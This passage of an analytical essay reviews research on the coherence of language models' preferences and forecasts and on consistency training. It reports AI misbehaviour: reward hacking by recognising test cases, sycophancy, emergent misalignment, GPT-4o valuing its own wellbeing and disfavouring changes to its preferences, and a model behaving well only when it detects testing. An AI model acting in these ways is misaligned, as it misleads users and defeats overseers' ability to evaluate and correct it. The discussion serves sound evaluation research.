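where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and variances that best fitted a sample of answers, and checked how well they predicted the rest.

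The predictions were better for more capable models, and cycles were rarer. Comparing three outcomes in pairs can produce eight patterns of choices, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility. GPT-4o and its smaller version gave mostly similar rankings in seven languages and under various wordings.

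Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models came closer to completeness, but they measured completeness by how confidently a model picked one outcome. The axiom allows indifference, so a model that picks neither of two outcomes confidently hasn't violated it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure, the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

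Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of indifference also hides one kind of inconsistency. Some models always answered "A" on close pairs, whichever outcome came first. Taken literally, these answers mean that the model prefers x to y and also y to x. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders, which turned the answers into an even split, and argued that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging improved the fit considerably, which is good evidence that the models had no strong preference between those outcomes. But a user who asks only once gets a choice that depends on the order of the options.

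### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that these tests were hard enough. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, identified a feature that made each outcome more or less desirable, and varied that feature to produce seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original fourth.

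The study used 100 of these ladders, each with seven versions of one statement, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. Each comparison had 20 trials, half of them with the order of the two statements reversed. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the versions in one ladder over one of the 30 alternatives. A curve passed if it never fell from one version to the next, a property called strict monotonicity in the study.

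| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | Curves that never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning greatly raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores but made little difference to two of the others and lowered GLM-4.5's score. Size didn't predict the results. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, slightly outscored GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this.

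A curve fails this measure if it falls at any step, whether from 0.50 to 0.45 or from 1 to 0. Without reasoning, 58.7% of GPT-5.4's curves fell at least once. Each curve has six steps, so if each failing curve fell only once, the model went the wrong way on 9.8% of all steps.

The trials also make the models' choices look firmer than they were. Ajayi and colleagues found that the models usually gave the same answer in nearly every trial, and call this decisive commitment. But they set the temperature to 0, so the software picked the most probable token. At that setting, a model that gives one statement a 51% probability and the other 49% will choose the first every time, and a slight change in wording can drop that statement's win rate from 1 to 0. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the same model would have split its answers almost evenly.

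A model can pass by ignoring the improvements. A program that always answers "A" chooses the ladder statement in exactly half the trials, because that statement comes first in half of them, so all 3,000 of its curves are flat and pass. The program would fail if asked to compare the versions with each other. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, but a statistical test found a rising trend in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any model. Some of its score therefore probably comes from comparisons in which the improvements made no difference. Ignoring an improvement can be reasonable, because no improvement to a kayak would make it preferable to preventing a famine.

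Another of Ajayi and colleagues' measures is more relevant to predicting a model's choices. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Its average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the seven versions. So a model's choices were mostly predictable from how good the version was, even though the curves often dipped. This is probably good enough for an assistant that picks restaurants. But if an assistant that allocates donor organs denied a patient an organ because his prospects had improved slightly, that would be a serious failure even if it were rare.

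### What counts as more of a value

The ladder test assumes that each version is better than the last, which is debatable for many values. Someone can coherently prefer a carbon tax of $50 a tonne to no tax, and no tax to a tax of $1,000. Her support would rise and then fall as the tax increased, so she would fail the test. Statements about US politics made up 29 of the 100 ladders.

Ajayi and colleagues left out statements with no clear direction of improvement, such as growth in the number of followers of a particular religion. Opus 4.6 then chose the feature to vary and wrote the versions. People reviewed them and marked 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked the result in three ways, one of which was whether each step changed only the intended feature. On that check, 9 of 146 ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers removed only the 22 that failed, so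 at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had not passed it.

Their best defence is that the tested models agreed with the order. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two versions from the same ladder directly, it chose the supposedly better one 99.0% of the time. Even if all its disagreements were about neighbouring versions, they would affect only 3.5% of neighbouring pairs, whereas its curves fell on at least 9.8% of steps. So in most cases where a curve fell, the model preferred the version lower on the curve when it compared the two directly. The inconsistency is therefore between the model's own choices, whether or not anyone else accepts the order.

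The results for different subjects are much weaker evidence. Averaged over the models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text. But four ladders covered life and species, three covered personal freedom and one covered religion, so one badly written ladder could explain much of the difference.

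The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes are very different, while neighbouring versions on a ladder differ only slightly. Just as a kitchen scale accurate to 50 grams can tell a melon from a grape but can't sort grapes by weight, a model can rank very different outcomes reliably and still choose inconsistently between similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence rises with size also rests on a wide range of models, some with fewer than a billion weights, so it can be true in general even if it doesn't hold among recent capable models.

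### Why trust might require coherence

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range that a society with many different outlooks can accept. Coherence matters because an evaluator can test only a sample of an agent's choices, and if those choices don't fit together, she can't tell how it will behave in situations she hasn't tested. Cooperation also depends on coherence, because people make commitments on the assumption that the other side will act on the same reasons later.

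Coherence and predictability are different, however. A program that always makes the same cyclical picks among tea, coffee and juice is incoherent but perfectly predictable. Coherent choices can also leave the next choice open. If a buyer picks apples over pears and pears over plums, we still don't know how they would rank cherries. As Andrews points out, many utility functions fit the same finite set of choices. The evaluator needs a simple pattern that continues to hold in new cases. Coherence makes such a pattern more likely, but she still has to test it on choices she didn't use to find it, as both studies did.

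### Coherent systems with bad aims

Even a perfectly coherent and predictable system can have terrible aims. A chess program that tries to lose every game can be as coherent as one that tries to win. Andrews stresses that the axioms don't restrict which objective a system pursues, so they can't replace other ways of evaluating it.

Mazeika and colleagues found examples of this. They gave GPT-4o choices involving different numbers of lives, fitted a curve to its utilities for each country, and used the curves to work out how many lives in one country it would exchange for one in another. By this calculation it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which their own preferences changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that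 they would resist such changes. (More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.)

These exchange rates come from fitted curves, and GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly. The rates don't show how it would actually allocate medicine. But if the curves do describe how it would choose, greater coherence would make its behaviour worse, because GPT-4o would apply the same bias in every case.

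Coherence can also make bad aims easier to find and correct. Mazeika and colleagues could calculate exchange rates only because one utility function fitted many choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a group of citizens would, and its agreement with the group on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A larger language model simulated the citizens, so the result shows that developers can change a model's preferences, but not that they know which preferences to give it.

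### Whether a utility function is the right model

Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the objection that anyone can fit a utility function to any set of choices. This is true if one can describe the options however one likes. The cycle of tea, coffee and juice disappears if "tea instead of coffee" and "tea instead of juice" count as different outcomes. But Mazeika and colleagues kept the descriptions fixed, and a model that chose at random would have failed their tests.

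A more serious problem is that a good fit doesn't show what a model's choices are based on. Any program that scores each statement separately and picks the higher score will avoid cycles, even if the score is only a count of cheerful words. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against such a simple explanation. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities influence other answers, but the models departed from them in a large share of cases.

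*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects expected utility as the standard for an AI system's values. It opposes what it calls the preferentist approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists that approach's assumptions: preferences adequately represent human values, rationality means maximizing preference satisfaction, and training AI systems on preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

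One of its objections is that some values may be impossible to measure on a single scale. Suppose a student thinks neither a career in law nor one in music is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 a year in law would make law the better choice. Yet she may reasonably still think neither is better, even with the extra money. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, but it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

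This also affects how to interpret the ladders. If a test forces the student to choose, she may pick law over music one day and music over better-paid law the next. This looks like a reversal, even though she never thought either option was better. Ajayi and colleagues' models had to answer "A" or "B", so some of their reversals could have the same cause. Allowing the answer "neither is better" would help separate these cases from real conflicts. But it would also give models an easy way to avoid inconsistency, so the evaluator would have to count how often they used it.

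*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a model that advises a buyer to offer less and a seller to ask for more isn't incoherent, because it is doing the same job for two clients. Consistency within a role still matters. An assistant that gave two identical buyers different advice for no reason would be hard to defend under any standard the people affected could have agreed on.

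### Judging an adviser without an answer key

The argument from error partly applies again when a model chooses on someone else's behalf. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) compares evaluators of language models to economists who ask people what they would pay for things that no market sells, such as a clean river. These economists can't check the answers against a price, so they check whether the answers change when they should. A person whose answers fail this check may have reached her mental limits. But if an adviser values one policy less than another that achieves only part of the same improvement, the advice is wrong.

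Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for a policy that would make rivers and lakes cleaner for an annual tax of between $20 and $3,000. They varied the policy, the region and the household's income. If the advice is sensible, support for the policy should fall as the tax rises. The advice should also imply that cleaning a whole region is worth at least as much as cleaning only the local part.

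In the first round, with a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still did so 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local area in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score. They could not score many comparisons because support stayed above one half even at the highest tax. They always listed "No" before "Yes", so a habit of picking the second option could explain some of the responses that barely changed as the tax rose.

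Haiku's answers also depended on the form of the question. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax worth paying for clean water, its median answers for a household with an income of $100,000 ranged from $575 to $1,650. Yet it had told a poorer household to accept a $3,000 tax. A household can't sensibly follow both pieces of advice, whatever clean water is worth.

Alexander and Kling conclude that coherence is necessary for trusting a model's judgment but not sufficient. A model could pass their tests by multiplying income by a fixed percentage and reducing the result for distant rivers, without considering anything else about the policy. The two models that passed also gave very different valuations. For a modest improvement to a distant watershed, Sonnet 5's answers imply that a household with an income of $75,000 should pay up to about $462 a year, while Terra's imply $925.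 The average among people in the original survey was $165. If the tax were $700, Sonnet 5 would usually advise the household against the policy and Terra would usually advise in favor.

A system doesn't have to pass every coherence test to be trustworthy, since a slight reversal between two nearly equal policies would do a household little harm. But it is reasonable to require that the system avoid large failures on the question the household is asking. Haiku's advice to vote "yes" was useless for deciding whether the tax was too high, because Haiku would have given the same advice at any price on the list. An evaluator also needs to know whether a model's actions match its stated values. Alexander and Kling couldn't test this because their models never paid for anything, and they suggest testing it with agents that can act.

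## Whether training for consistency improves a model

When a model fails a consistency test, its developers can try to correct the fault by adding consistency to the training objective. Like the test, this training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But if it rewards only agreement between answers, it provides no information about which of two conflicting answers to keep.

### Scoring answers as a group

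The broadest case for such training is *Position*, the 2026 paper that calls for optimizing language models for self-consistency. It proposes a function φ that scores a group of questions together with the model's answers. In its simplest form, φ uses a relation R between the questions and a relation S that their answers should then have, much like P and Q in the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues:

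φ = −1 if the questions satisfy R but the answers don't satisfy S, and 0 otherwise

Training for consistency would lower the rate at which a model's answers to related questions violate a required relation. For example, training might require the model to give the same answer whether or not the user mentions her own guess. This targets sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training could also require the same answer to a question and its translation into another language. Other relations require the answers to differ, as with a claim and its negation.

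These relations are easy to get wrong. In one of *Position*'s examples, R holds when two statements contradict each other, and S requires opposite verdicts on them. The statements are that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. They can't both be true, but both are false. Meiji's son succeeded him in 1912, and the era began in 1868 as feudal rule was ending. A model that correctly called both statements false would score −1. The rule should have forbidden only calling both true. A person can investigate the false alarm that a faulty rule like this causes in a test, but in training the rule pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

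*Position* also applies φ to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. If a chatbot flatters its users but says that it doesn't, φ registers the mismatch. Developers can remove the mismatch by training the chatbot either to stop flattering users or to admit that it flatters them. Either change would make the chatbot consistent, so the developers have to decide which one they want.

### Ways to impose consistency

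*Position* describes three ways to combine φ with an ordinary training objective. A hard constraint allows only weights that satisfy the relation. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, so in practice software discards conflicting answers while the model is in use. A soft constraint adds the average of φ, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the ordinary objective. The third method, posterior regularization, finds the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's current one and moves the model towards it. Developers usually approximate this by generating many answers, keeping the groups that agree, and fine-tuning the model on them.

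Suppose the training text leads a model to say "yes" with probability 0.8 when asked whether a herbal remedy works, and 0.6 when asked whether it is useless. The objective penalizes the squared distance from those two figures, and a soft constraint adds λ times the square of the amount by which the two probabilities sum to more than 1. With λ at 0, the model keeps 0.8 and 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities that minimize the objective are 0.7 and 0.5, which halves the excess. As λ grows, they approach 0.6 and 0.4, but increasing λ adds no information about whether the remedy works.

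Andrews proposes using the size of a violation as the penalty, measured by the sure loss L(p) for probabilities and by 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index for purchases. An all-or-nothing φ gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.41 for a claim and its negation the same score as 0.6 and 0.6. The sure loss is 0.005 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, so the model gets credit for partial progress. But a lower sure loss doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts, because training may move one forecast much further than the other. Andrews recommends using these penalties alongside other training signals.

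*Position* reports no experiments of its own. Its evidence is that many existing methods, including training against misleading hints and training on a model's own evaluations, fit the same formula. That makes the formula useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show that training on some relations will make a model consistent in general. *Position* suggests that such training may, because models trained to follow some instructions also learn to follow instructions that weren't in their training data.

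### Whether a repair carries over to other checks

Fluri and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in 2023, using prompts as a simple substitute for training. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to write the opposite of each forecasting question and then answer both together. In a separate experiment, they told the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. The table gives the share of strong violations.

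| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

Having the models write the opposite question reduced negation violations in both models but increased paraphrase violations. Having them restate the question in a standard form failed to make their answers to paraphrases more consistent, partly because they didn't restate different paraphrases in the same way. The evidence for side effects comes from small samples. GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, or from 13 to 18 of 104 sets, and there were only 51 sets for Bayes' rule. Fluri and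 colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving results on one check doesn't necessarily improve results on the others.

Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic repair, called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question with the negation check, it does the following:

1. It writes the negation of the question.
2. It asks an ordinary model, the base forecaster, for a probability for each version.
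3. It calculates the coherent pair of probabilities that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those two forecasts.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

Suppose the base forecaster gives 0.8 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. These forecasts imply odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1 in favour of the claim. For this check, the trader chooses their geometric mean, 2 to 1, so ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.67 for the claim.

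ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, a paraphrase of it and a paraphrase of the paraphrase, with forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster averages each question with the next and returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which are as far apart as before. The procedure can also run on its own results, which brings more forecasts into each answer. This takes a lot of computation, since four rounds with pairs of questions require 16 forecasts from the base model for every answer.

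Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds of repair with GPT-4o-mini. Forecasts became more consistent on the repaired checks, most of all on negation, and more rounds helped. Repairing both negation and paraphrase improved consistency on both. But neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved.

The lack of better accuracy is compatible with the theorem that some repairs reduce error whatever the truth is. The theorem covers the forecasts for the claim and its negation together, while an accuracy score for the original question counts only the first. If the evidence supports 0.8, changing 0.8 to 0.67 raises the expected Brier score for the original question from 0.16 to about 0.18. The negation's expected score improves by more, from 0.25 to about 0.18, but the accuracy score doesn't include that improvement. A repair of this kind helps with the original question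 only if the second forecast adds information the first one lacked. If the second forecast came from overlooking the word "not", the repair would make the original forecast worse.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train a forecaster on the outcomes of forecasting questions and see whether its consistency improves. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning. The trained model had fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although consistency was not part of the training objective.

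Together with the ArbitrageForecaster result, this suggests that better forecasting produces consistency more dependably than consistency produces better forecasting. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. The sure loss is a lower bound on error, so very accurate forecasts must be nearly coherent, but coherent forecasts needn't be accurate. The two experiments don't settle the matter, because ArbitrageForecaster adjusted a model's forecasts without changing its weights, whereas Chandak and colleagues changed the weights. Their training might also have taught the model to read questions more carefully, which would improve accuracy and consistency separately.

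Training on good examples of reasoning is another option. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and that the gains carried over to new tasks. Those predictions give the model specific probabilities to learn from, while a penalty for inconsistency indicates only that its probabilities don't fit together.

Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly for one form of probabilistic coherence, the martingale property. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to have after learning more. Suppose a model has seen six heads in ten tosses of a coin and gives each of the next two tosses a 0.6 chance of heads. If it would raise its forecast for the second toss to 0.75 after heads on the first and lower it to 0.5 after tails, the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 ×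 0.5 = 0.65, which violates the property because it differs from 0.6. Kim and colleagues found violations in language models' predictions and reduced them by fine-tuning on a consistency penalty. But a model that gives every toss a 0.5 chance of heads, regardless of earlier results, also has the martingale property, so the reduction alone is not evidence of better forecasts.

### When agreement preserves a fault

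*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested consistency training on models with known faults. The researchers began with seven open models, which had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned copies of them to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.
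- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation is reliance on an irrelevant clue, here the word "ambiance" as a sign of a positive restaurant review.
- Sycophancy, in this study, is confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured how often each fault occurred before and after. Five of the methods generate answers for the model to train on. One picks the answer to which the model gives the highest average probability per token, and another has a separate program pick the best of three answers. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with one given in another format, a fourth has the model revise a draft, and a fifth has it score its own answer. The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and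 one with a misleading cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the misleading prompt as it would to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity on the misleading prompt to match its activity on the plain one.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on their own answers without scoring, selecting or revising them. They call this greedy self-training because the software picks the most probable token at each step when writing those answers. The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

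| Fault | Rate before | Greedy self-training | Range across the five answer-generating methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −7.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −0.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +1.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −0.7 | −1.7 to +7.8 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

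Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse. The large reductions under ACT and BCT are less impressive than they look. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, models averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, compared with more than 52% after the other methods. A model that can hardly answer exam questions may also be unable to cheat on a task. (The exam figures are themselves doubtful. For the same 482 runs of the other five methods, the study's averages by method are all above 52%, but its averages by model are all below 43%.)

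The study also gives a formal condition under which selection makes a fault worse. Suppose a method generates k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s rises, selection can't reduce the rate of misaligned answers and usually raises it, and increasing k never weakens this effect. If η never rises, the effect is reversed. For example, if 60% of a model's answers flatter the user and these always score higher than the honest ones, picking the best of three gives a flattering answer 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time. If the honest answers always score higher, the figure is 0.6³, or about 22%.

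This condition explains little of the experimental results. In most cases η varied by less than ten points, and training worked about as well with one answer per question as with several. The researchers conclude that the main cause was that the training answers differed from those the models would normally give. Sycophancy may be an exception. Greedy self-training left it almost unchanged on average, while four of the five answer-generating methods increased it, so selection or revision may have contributed. But in direct comparisons on the same models, only one method differed significantly from greedy self-training.

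The researchers suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. As evidence, they report that the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. The evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of testing whether one model's behaviour survives a change in the prompt. Stability may also depend on model size. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment decreased.

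Training a model to agree with itself can entrench a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. Developers sample three answers, take a majority vote, and train the model to reproduce the results. The majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. If the model learns that rate exactly and the developers repeat the procedure twice more, its error rate rises to about 72% and then 80%. If it had started at 40%, the same three rounds would have lowered it to about 20%. Majority voting pushes the model towards whichever answer it already gives more often. A wrong answer therefore becomes entrenched if it is already the model's usual answer, the model still gives it when training changes the question, and no other part of training supplies the right one.

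### What defenders can reply

Defenders of consistency training can point out that few developers start with a model that confirms 78% of users' wrong answers. The same methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned version (−0.2 points). According to the study, earlier work on ACT used ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually good, so copying those answers reinforced good behaviour.

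The study uses the same point to explain why ACT and BCT increased sycophancy. It argues that its models were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This doesn't fit its own example well, because the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with. Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the models' abilities in general.

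*Position* advises developers to train for consistency together with an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or to limit how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Otherwise, the model may avoid contradictions by becoming vague or overcautious. The entrenchment experiments didn't test this advice, because their last stage of training used only the models' own answers or a consistency penalty. Several of their methods also don't compare answers to related questions. For example, one has a model score its own answer, which is closer to ordinary self-training than to optimizing φ. Even so, developers still need to know that a model's usual behaviour is good before they make it more uniform, and they can't learn this by checking whether its answers agree.

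*Position* also considers the worry that strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. *Position* replies that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. Such a report would be useful, but the training can compare a model's descriptions only with behaviour that the developers see, so a model that behaved well only when observed and described itself as well-behaved would pass.

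### Inspecting a model and training it

A consistency test becomes less informative once developers train a model to pass it. Suppose a model answers 200 yes/no questions and their negations and makes 30 errors, each in a different pair, so all 30 show up as conflicts. Training then removes every conflict, making both answers right in 15 of those pairs and both wrong in the other 15. The model still gives 30 wrong answers, but the test no longer detects any of them.

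The same thing happens in the majority voting example. At first, the model is wrong 60% of the time and two runs disagree 48% of the time, which could warn a user not to rely on the answer. After three rounds of training, the model is wrong 80% of the time but two runs disagree only 32% of the time, so users get this warning less often even though the model makes more errors.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues warn that the law could apply to their own checks. They found correlations between consistency and accuracy in models released before the ten checks were published. A model trained on those checks could score well without forecasting any better, and the correlations would then be a poor guide to its accuracy. To make this harder, they suggest drawing checks at random during training,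 or using a second model to search for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them only for inspection. ArbitrageForecaster's repairs did not carry over to other checks, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes to train general consistency, but it suggests that those checks can still reveal errors after a narrow repair. A developer could train on negation and paraphrase and reserve the checks on conditional probabilities, which best predicted accuracy among Paleka and colleagues' forecasters. She would have to leave the reserved checks out of every decision about training. If she trained ten versions of a model and released the one that did best on those checks, she would be optimizing for them too.
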